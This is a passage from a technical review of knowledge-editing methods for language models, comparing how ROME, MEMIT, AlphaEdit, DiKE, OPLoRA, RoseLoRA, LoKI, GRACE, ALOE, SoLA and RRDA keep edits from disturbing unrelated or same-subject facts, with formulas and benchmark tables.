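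*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) is more favourable to freezing. It reports that edits survived later training better when the edited layer was frozen, or when the layers being trained were farther from it. Knowledge from the original training was less sensitive to the choice of layers. The researchers suggest that this knowledge is spread over many layers, while an edit is concentrated in one or a few. If they are right, freezing a few layers would protect edits more than it would protect the general knowledge that AdaLoRA-L is meant to preserve.

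Fine-tuning on 170,000 examples changes a model far more than a single edit does, so one edit would cause much smaller losses than these.

### Facts about the same subject

For some pairs of facts, no choice of layer can keep an edit to one from reaching the other. In a language model, each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The prompts "OpenAI's chief scientist is" and "OpenAI's CEO is" therefore have identical hidden states at "OpenAI" in every layer, because the words that distinguish them come later. An edit that acts at this token changes the hidden state there equally for both prompts, whichever layer is edited.

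ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all act at the last token of the subject. *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model gathers many attributes of a subject into the same hidden state and later extracts the relevant one. Changing that state to correct one attribute can therefore distort the others.

The FINE-KED dataset pairs each of 3,085 edits with a second fact about the same subject, to test whether the edit changes that fact too. After ROME was used to make "Angora" the head of state of Guinea, LLaMA-3 also gave Angora as the country's capital instead of Conakry. With AlphaEdit, the model still named Conakry, but after an edit to the footballer Christian Atsu's birthplace, it said that Atsu was a citizen of Germany, not Ghana.

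The table compares LLaMA-3's results on FINE-KED with its results on CounterFact's neighbours. Every editor reached at least 98% edit success on both datasets.

| Editor | Same subject, different fact (%) | Different subject, same kind of fact (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9 | 85.9 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on changes | 62.8 | 7.0 |
| ROME | 53.0 | 77.3 |
| MEMIT | 61.5 | 80.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 65.6 | 78.5 |
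| DiKE | 70.6 | 82.8 |

The two columns use different measures. FINE-KED requires the right answer to be the model's top prediction, while CounterFact only requires it to be more probable than the new answer. Still, the two methods show opposite patterns. ROME lowered the model's score by 28 points on other facts about the same subject and by only 9 on facts about other subjects. Fine-tuning lowered it by 18 points on the same subject and 79 on others.

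A likely reason is that ROME ties its change to the subject, while fine-tuning can attach the new answer to any part of the prompt, including the words that specify the kind of fact. LoRA and AdaLoRA edits also come from ordinary training, so their results may be closer to those in the fine-tuning row. Zhang and colleagues did not test either one.

FINE-KED's prompts put the relation first, as in "The name of the capital city of Guinea is". The model has therefore read the relation before it reaches "Guinea", so its states there differ between questions. The large losses show that these states still overlap too much for these editors to separate them. Other methods may be able to, since the trained addresses in *ALOE* separated same-subject prompts almost perfectly.

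DiKE, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, tries to separate the facts within one layer. It first trains a small network to split a subject's state into two vectors, one for the fact being edited and one for everything else. Training requires the first vector to be enough for the model to recall the target fact, the second to be enough for it to recall other facts about the subject, and the two together to reconstruct the original state. DiKE then changes only the first vector and calculates a weight update that produces the new state:

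ΔW = (MᵀM + I)⁻¹ ΔW₀

Here ΔW₀ is a MEMIT-style update, M is the matrix that the small network uses to extract the unrelated facts from the subject's state, and I is the identity matrix. The formula shrinks any part of the update that would disturb those facts. If M multiplies a direction by σ, the update in that direction shrinks by a factor of 1 + σ². For example, a tenth of the change remains when σ = 3, and all of it remains when σ = 0. The factor acts on the output side, so it limits what the edit writes but not which prompts trigger it.

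DiKE edits only layer 8 of LLaMA-3, yet it preserved more same-subject facts than MEMIT, which edits several layers. It still lost about ten points compared with the unedited model. Zhang and colleagues did not compare DiKE at different depths, so another layer might do somewhat better.

ROME can get part of this protection without the extra network. When Zhang and colleagues gave it three other facts about each subject to preserve during the edit, its FINE-KED score rose from 53.0% to 62.3%. But this requires finding suitable facts for every edit. DiKE's network takes about four hours to train for LLaMA-3 and then works for new subjects, although each edit takes another 35 seconds.

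The problem gets worse when one subject needs several corrections. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) calls this same-subject editing and points out that the usual tests miss it because they change only one fact per subject. Zhang and colleagues tried up to eight edits per subject. ROME's results declined sharply as the number of edits grew, while DiKE preserved more of the other facts than any other method tested and still made nearly all of the edits successfully in most settings.

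## Limiting an edit inside the chosen layer

Besides KLOD's change to the training loss, researchers have tried three ways to narrow an edit without moving it to another layer. Projection removes certain directions from the update, sparsity leaves most of the weights unchanged, and a gate switches the edit off for inputs that don't resemble the edited prompt. Gates have given the most consistent locality, but they often leave the edit off for rewordings that need it.

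### AlphaEdit: projecting away protected inputs

AlphaEdit starts from a sample of inputs that the edit should not affect. As Lin and colleagues describe it, the method projects the weight change onto the null space of the matrix of keys, the vectors that enter the edited MLP matrix. The null space holds every direction perpendicular to all the protected keys. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span those keys, the edited matrix is

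W′ = W + ΔP, where P = I − QQᵀ

For a protected key k, Pk is zero, so W′k equals Wk exactly. ROME uses statistics of other keys, which keeps the edit's effect on those keys' outputs small only on average.

The protection also holds when several layers are edited. If the first edited layer's output for a protected prompt is unchanged, the next edited layer receives the prompt's original states, and so on up the network. This is true only if the sample covers the states of all the prompt's tokens.

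The two-number example from earlier shows what projection does. The edited prompt about OpenAI's chief scientist has the state (1, 0), and the question about its CEO has (0.5, 0.87). Suppose the editor protects the CEO question. Removing that question's direction from A's single row, (1, 0), leaves (0.75, −0.43). This reduces the edited prompt's overlap with the row to 0.75, so the editor divides the row by 0.75 to restore the full effect, which gives (1, −0.58). The table shows the push towards "Pachocki" before and after.

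| Prompt | Push without projection | Push with projection |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | 10 | 10 |
| Paraphrase | 8 | 4.5 |
| OpenAI's CEO (protected) | 5 | 0 |
| Author of *Pan Tadeusz* (not protected) | 1 | −4.7 |

The paraphrase now gets a push of less than the 6 it needs, so it keeps the old answer. Raising the edit's full strength from 10 to 13.3 would change that answer without changing the answer to the CEO question. Projection can therefore make an edit work when no strength would have worked without it.

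But the *Pan Tadeusz* question was outside the sample, and the edit now affects it almost five times as much. The push is negative, so the answer doesn't change to "Pachocki". However, a real edit also changes the scores of other words, and those changes would grow too. The edit can also affect some unprotected inputs less. For example, the push on a state of (0.6, 0.8), which is close to the CEO question's, would fall from 6 to 1.4.

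Each protected input reduces the space available to the edit. In two dimensions, protecting a second question would leave no room for the edit. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, but a large sample of protected inputs can use up all of them. A practical method then has to leave unprotected the directions in which the sample varies very little, so the edit still slightly affects the protected inputs.

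Li and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on long series of edits: 839 from CounterFact, 1,301 from ZsRE and 1,266 from KnowEdit, a benchmark that covers several kinds of knowledge. The results are percentages.

| Model and dataset | Edit success | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, CounterFact | 82.1 | 12.9 | 83.8 |
| Llama 2, KnowEdit | 96.9 | 80.1 | 100.0 |
| Llama 2, ZsRE | 97.7 | 89.1 | 100.0 |
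| Llama 3.1, CounterFact | 98.2 | 81.3 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1, KnowEdit | 99.6 | 79.8 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.1, ZsRE | 99.4 | 90.1 | 52.7 |

On two of the three datasets, AlphaEdit left every locality answer in Llama 2 unchanged but changed about half or more in Llama 3.1. An exact guarantee for the sample evidently provides little assurance about other prompts. The published settings may also suit Llama 2 better than Llama 3.1.

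AlphaEdit did badly at editing library calls in EDAPIBench. It produced the new call for only 0.8% to 7.1% of the edited prompts and lowered locality by 11 to 19 points. The BLEU scores of the completions it was meant to correct fell from around 38 to between 1 and 16. Its peak memory use averaged 17.2 gigabytes, the highest of the ten methods, compared with about 11.8 for most of the others.

### OPLoRA: projecting away the matrix's main directions

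OPLoRA needs no sample of inputs. Xiong and Xie instead protect the k strongest directions of the weight matrix itself, on both the input and output sides:

ΔW = (I − UₖUₖᵀ) BA (I − VₖVₖᵀ)

Uₖ again holds the output sides of those directions, and Vₖ holds the input sides. The right factor removes any part of a hidden state that lies along the strong input directions before the update acts on it. The left factor removes any part of the update's output that lies along the strong output directions.

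Projecting the update on both the input and output sides leaves W's output for each of its k strongest input directions exactly the same as before. If only the output side were projected, the update could still add something new to the output for an input along one of those directions.

That guarantee covers the k protected directions, but a prompt's hidden state usually also has components outside them, and the update can respond to those. The projection can also interfere with the edit itself. If W's strongest input direction in the example were (1, 0), the update could not change the answer to the edited prompt but could still change the answer to the paraphrase.

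Xiong and Xie trained Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on commonsense questions, mathematics and code. After each training run, they averaged the scores on three tests of other abilities. With k = 128, OPLoRA scored 0.4 to 2.0 points higher than plain LoRA in all six settings. The largest gain came after training Llama 2 on mathematics, where OPLoRA averaged 51.7% and LoRA 49.6%. OPLoRA also did better on mathematics itself, so weaker training doesn't explain the gain. After Llama 2's commonsense training, OPLoRA with k = 16 had exactly the same three scores as LoRA, which is either a coincidence or a copying error.

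OPLoRA adds a modest amount of time. Finding the strong directions took 5.5 minutes, and training on the commonsense data took 6 hours 12 minutes instead of 5 hours 13 minutes. The experiments all trained on whole tasks, so they don't show whether OPLoRA would protect the neighbours of a single edited fact.

### RoseLoRA: changing fewer weights

RoseLoRA limits how many entries of a matrix an edit can change. After each training step, it scores the entries of A and B much as AdaLoRA does and keeps only the highest-scoring ones in each row of A and each column of B. The share it keeps starts at 100% and gradually falls, to 5% in Wang and colleagues' editing experiments.

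If aᵢ is the share of nonzero entries in row i of A, and bᵢ the share in column i of B, then

share of W that changes ≤ Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ

If only 5% of the entries in each of the two vectors that form a rank-one update are nonzero, the update can change at most 0.25% of the matrix. The experiments used rank 4, so at least 99% of each edited matrix stayed the same.

An edit that changes only 1% of a layer's weights can still affect nearly every hidden state that passes through it. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, each row of A uses about 205 numbers from every hidden state, and those are seldom all zero. Using fewer numbers can even make the edit less selective. If the numbers are similar in size, an unrelated state typically receives about 7% of the intended change (1/√205), compared with 1.6% when the row uses all 4,096. Sparsity limits side effects more directly on the output side, where each column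 of B can change only 5% of the outputs.

RoseLoRA nevertheless did well on single facts. It learned at least 98% of the edits on four datasets, with locality of 83.4% on recent WikiData facts and 90.9% to 92.5% on the other three. The AdaLoRA scores that Wang and colleagues quote for comparison look unreliable, because every competing method has identical scores on two of the datasets. But RoseLoRA's locality is also higher than the 56% to 81% that *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* reports for AdaLoRA on the same four datasets.

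Sparsity may not fully explain RoseLoRA's good results. For knowledge edits, Wang and colleagues also capped the sum of squared entries at 0.003 in each of A and B. Leaving aside LoRA's scaling constant, this limits the norm of BA to 0.003, an extremely small change. They didn't test the cap and the sparsity separately. The cap might also help explain why RoseLoRA learned so few edits when Yang and colleagues gave it 1,000.

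The whole-task experiments with RoseLoRA had no such cap, and sparsity sometimes helped there too. Training LLaMA 7B on commonsense questions lowered its score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 48.6% to 9.0% with LoRA but only to 47.8% with RoseLoRA. The gap was much smaller when Llama 2 7B was trained to follow instructions. Its TriviaQA score fell from 52.5% to 23.5% with LoRA and to 30.1% with RoseLoRA.

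### LoKI: spreading the changes across layers

In *LoKI* (Low-damage Knowledge Implanting), Wang, Ping and colleagues (2026) look for weights that contribute little to the model's general performance and train only those. They select the same number of weights from every layer instead of concentrating the edit in a few layers. LoKI is a different method from LOKI, which chooses layers separately for each edit.

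The method works on rows of the MLP's down-projection, each of which produces one number in the layer's output. For each row it calculates

Attr = ∫₀¹ ∂L(αz)/∂z dα

where z is what the row contributes, L is the model's score for the target answer, and α scales the contribution from zero up to its actual value. In practice LoKI averages the gradient at seven points along the way. It repeats this over questions from MMLU, finds the rows that most often score lowest within each layer, and freezes everything else. Training can therefore write only to certain coordinates of the residual stream, but the trained rows still respond to whatever the MLP receives.

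The scoring is slow but happens only once per model. It took 9.7 seconds per question for Llama 3.1 8B on an RTX 4090. An earlier version of *LoKI* used 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and took 16.1 seconds per question on an A100, or nearly 13 hours in total.

Even low-scoring rows matter to the model's performance. When Wang, Ping and colleagues set the lowest-scoring 1% of rows to zero, average performance on six benchmarks fell by 11%, and the GSM8K score dropped from 84.5% to 57.9%. Zeroing the highest-scoring 1% reduced average performance by 37%.

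They tested the even spread by training Qwen2.5-0.5B to rank search results. Each version trained 10% of the rows.

| Rows trained | Average loss on six benchmarks (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.4 |
| Lowest-scoring in each layer (LoKI) | 8.9 | 20.5 |
| Lowest-scoring in the whole model | 30.5 | 9.8 |
| Highest-scoring in the whole model | 39.0 | 11.0 |

Spreading the rows evenly across layers mattered more than whether their scores were high or low. LoKI wasn't compared with a random choice of rows in each layer, which might have done nearly as well.

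This result may be compatible with AdaLoRA-L's, although it seems to count against that method. In Llama 3.1, Wang, Ping and colleagues found that the highest- and lowest-scoring rows are concentrated in the same layers. If Qwen2.5 is similar, choosing the lowest-scoring rows across the whole model would concentrate training in layers where other rows matter a great deal, and AdaLoRA-L might well leave such layers out. The amount of learning also differs. The ranking dataset has 2.28 million examples, and training on that many in a few layers could distort those layers far more than learning a single library call would.

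LoKI did less damage than LoRA on a larger model. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained to call software functions, its scores on the six benchmarks fell by an average of 1.2% with LoKI and 16.1% with LoRA, while its accuracy on the new task was about the same (58.9% and 58.3%). Combining LoKI with low-rank training cut the number of trained parameters from 563 million to 16 million and barely changed the drop in benchmark scores, though accuracy on the new task fell to 57.2%. Wang, Ping and colleagues did not test LoKI on individual facts.

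### GRACE and A-GRACE: replacing the output for matching inputs

GRACE stores a key k, taken from the edited prompt's hidden state, and a trained value v. For a later input with state h, the edited layer returns

v if ‖h − k‖ < ε, and its usual output otherwise

where ε is the radius within which an input counts as a match. Outside that radius the edit has no effect at all, which neither projection nor sparsity can promise for an arbitrary prompt. A-GRACE adds a small encoder, trained to bring rewordings of a prompt closer together and push other prompts apart, so that more rewordings fall within the radius.

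The table gives their results on EDAPIBench, in per cent.

| Model | Editor | Edit success | Generalization | Portability | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | GRACE | 97.8 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 99.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | A-GRACE | 96.2 | 88.3 | 47.6 | 97.8 |
| CodeGemma | GRACE | 24.2 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 97.3 |
| CodeGemma | A-GRACE | 24.1 | 18.1 | 1.8 | 97.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | GRACE | 71.6 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 86.3 |
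| DeepSeek-Coder | A-GRACE | 73.3 | 63.2 | 43.1 | 83.1 |

On Qwen2.5-Coder, A-GRACE nearly matched AdaLoRA-L's generalization (90.8%) and had much better locality (97.8% against 88.1%). It fell well behind on portability, where AdaLoRA-L wrote the new call in about three quarters of the other programs. Lin and colleagues suggest that the encoder learned to recognize simple rewordings but not new situations that need the same function.

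CodeGemma's low edit success probably has another cause. The edited prompt should match its own key, so if the model still writes the old call, the fault is probably in the stored value rather than the gate. Edits to CodeGemma fail three times out of four, so the editor's high locality there means much less.

### ALOE: learning when an edit should act

ALOE builds the gate into the edited MLP matrix. Li and colleagues give each edit its own address and write, and add a threshold:

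output = Wh + U g(h), where g(h) = φ(α(Vᵀh̄ − τ))

Here h̄ is the hidden state scaled to length one, V holds the addresses, U holds the writes, and each edit has its own threshold τ and steepness α. The function φ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 but is exactly 0 for inputs far enough below the threshold.

In the running example, a threshold of 0.7 and a steepness of 50 would work for all four prompts. The gate would open almost fully for the edited prompt (overlap 1.0) and the paraphrase (0.8). It would stay shut for the CEO question (0.5) and the *Pan Tadeusz* question (0.1), however strong the edit. But it would also stay shut for a paraphrase with an overlap of only 0.55.

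ALOE builds the operator in four steps:

1. It learns addresses from rewordings, unrelated prompts, and prompts about the same subject with a different relation.
2. It adjusts them using hidden states recorded while the model generates text, because these differ from the states on prepared prompts.
3. It sets each threshold so that, where possible, the closest unwanted state gives zero and the weakest wanted one gives 0.9.
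4. It fits all the writes together, to allow for gates that open for more than one edit.

Across three models and three datasets, ALOE had 95.5% to 99.9% edit success and 98.1% to 100% locality, but only 21.7% to 47.2% generalization. AlphaEdit did better on ZsRE in Llama 2, with the same 100% locality and 89.1% generalization, but it was far less consistent across models.

Edits often fail to carry over to reworded prompts because the gates barely open for them. After 839 CounterFact edits in Llama 3.1, the matching gate opened to an average of 0.86 for the original prompts and 0.06 for rewordings. In a separate test, run before the second and third steps, the learned addresses had recognized 99% of the prompts they should have, so later fitting the gates to recorded states may have made them too strict. Li and colleagues found that the third step lowered generalization slightly, but this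 doesn't account for most of the gap.

They also removed the steps one at a time. Without the second step, edit success fell by 55 points. Without the third, edit success fell by 25 points and locality fell by 96.5 points, even though the edits stayed in the same layer.

Storage grows with every edit. In Llama 3.1 8B, where the down-projection matrix has 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs, each edit adds about 18,400 parameters. After roughly 3,200 edits, the added parameters would outnumber those in the original matrix.

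### SoLA: a separate LoRA module for each edit

SoLA, the system of routed LoRA modules in *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, freezes each module after training and stores the last token's hidden state as a key. For each new input, the first edited layer finds the nearest key and activates the matching module if the distance is below 0.01. The other edited layers use the same routing decision.

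Freezing the keys avoids a problem in MELO, an earlier system that groups edits into clusters and moves the cluster centres as edits arrive. The more often MELO moved its centres, the more often it later activated the wrong module.

It also makes edits reversible. A T5 model originally placed the star Nu Cancri in the constellation Hydra, and an edit corrected this to Cancer. Deleting the edit's key restored the original answer without disturbing a separate edit. With ordinary LoRA, undoing one of several edits in the same matrix is harder, because later edits were trained with it in place.

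In the depth test mentioned earlier, the researchers edited BERT, a 12-layer model, to change how it classified US Supreme Court documents. They measured retention as accuracy on documents outside the edits.

| Layers edited | Accuracy on edited documents, after all edits (%) | Retention (%) | Editing time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 61 | 96 | 9.2 |
| 3–5 | 68 | 96 | 8.1 |
| 6–8 | 70 | 97 | 7.0 |
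| 9–11 | 95 | 97 | 6.0 |

Changing the rank from 1 to 10 also left retention at 96% to 97%, while accuracy on the edited documents ranged from 71% to 95%. Most other documents probably never activated a module because the matching distance was so small. The test measured accuracy on a general set of documents, so it would not show whether the gate can distinguish an edited document from a very similar one.

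### RRDA: a second adapter to protect other answers

Zhang and Huang (2026), in *When to Write and When to Suppress*, store each edit as a line of text outside the model. Their system, RRDA, uses a router to decide whether a prompt is relevant to a stored edit. If the prompt is relevant, RRDA adds the edit's text to it and switches on an adapter trained to favour the new answer. Otherwise, RRDA leaves the text out and switches on a different adapter, trained to favour the original answer.

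On ZsRE with Llama 3.1 8B, the model scored the original answer higher on 88.0% of locality prompts, compared with 76.3% for a single adapter using the same router and stored text. On CounterFact the gain was smaller, from 87.8% to 91.9%. The baselines were simplified versions of published methods, so the comparison applies only to those versions.

These scores don't measure whether the model's behaviour stayed the same. The unedited Llama model preferred the original answer on only 82.0% of the ZsRE locality prompts, so the second adapter must have changed some answers to score higher. Those changes may be useful, but the edit was supposed to leave the answers to these prompts unchanged.

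Most of the improvement came from the stored text. On ZsRE, overall accuracy was 43.8% with neither text nor adapters, 84.1% with the text alone, and 89.5% with the full system.

No router worked well on every dataset. One that looked for the subject's name correctly excluded 98% of CounterFact's locality prompts but none of ZsRE's, because those mention the edited subject. One that compared meanings correctly excluded 90% on ZsRE but only 49% on CounterFact, where neighbouring facts have similar meanings. A gate therefore moves the problem of overlap to the decision about which prompts are relevant, where the system can apply an edit to an unrelated prompt or fail to apply it to a relevant one.

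### Layer choice once an edit has a gate

While a gate is fully closed, the model gives its original output no matter which layer holds the edit. Layer choice can then affect locality only through prompts that open the gate by mistake. SoLA's nearly constant retention fits this. So does a test of RRDA's edit adapter on CounterFact, where locality was 87.8% whether the adapter changed one kind of attention matrix or every kind of matrix in the model. However, that test varied the type of matrix, not the depth.

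Removing the calibrated thresholds lowered locality by 96.5 points in Li and colleagues' experiment, while AdaLoRA-L's layer selection raised it by at most 39 points over AdaLoRA. The models, data and number of edits all differ, but a working gate can do more for locality than moving the edit to other layers. Projection may also make the choice of layers matter less, since LOKI's layer selection improved locality much less once projection was in place.

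The choice of layer still affects whether the edit works, as SoLA's accuracy on edited documents shows. The new answer may be easier to write into later layers, or the hidden states there may make it easier to recognize when the edit applies. SoLA's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the method uses the same layer to read the input and to start writing the edit.

An experiment could keep the LoRA modules in the last three layers and move only the layer used to determine whether they activate. If generalization changed, the choice of layer for recognizing an edit would matter separately from the choice of layer for making it. This experiment would be especially useful for ALOE, because its main weakness is recognizing rewordings and Li and colleagues tested it with only one edited layer.
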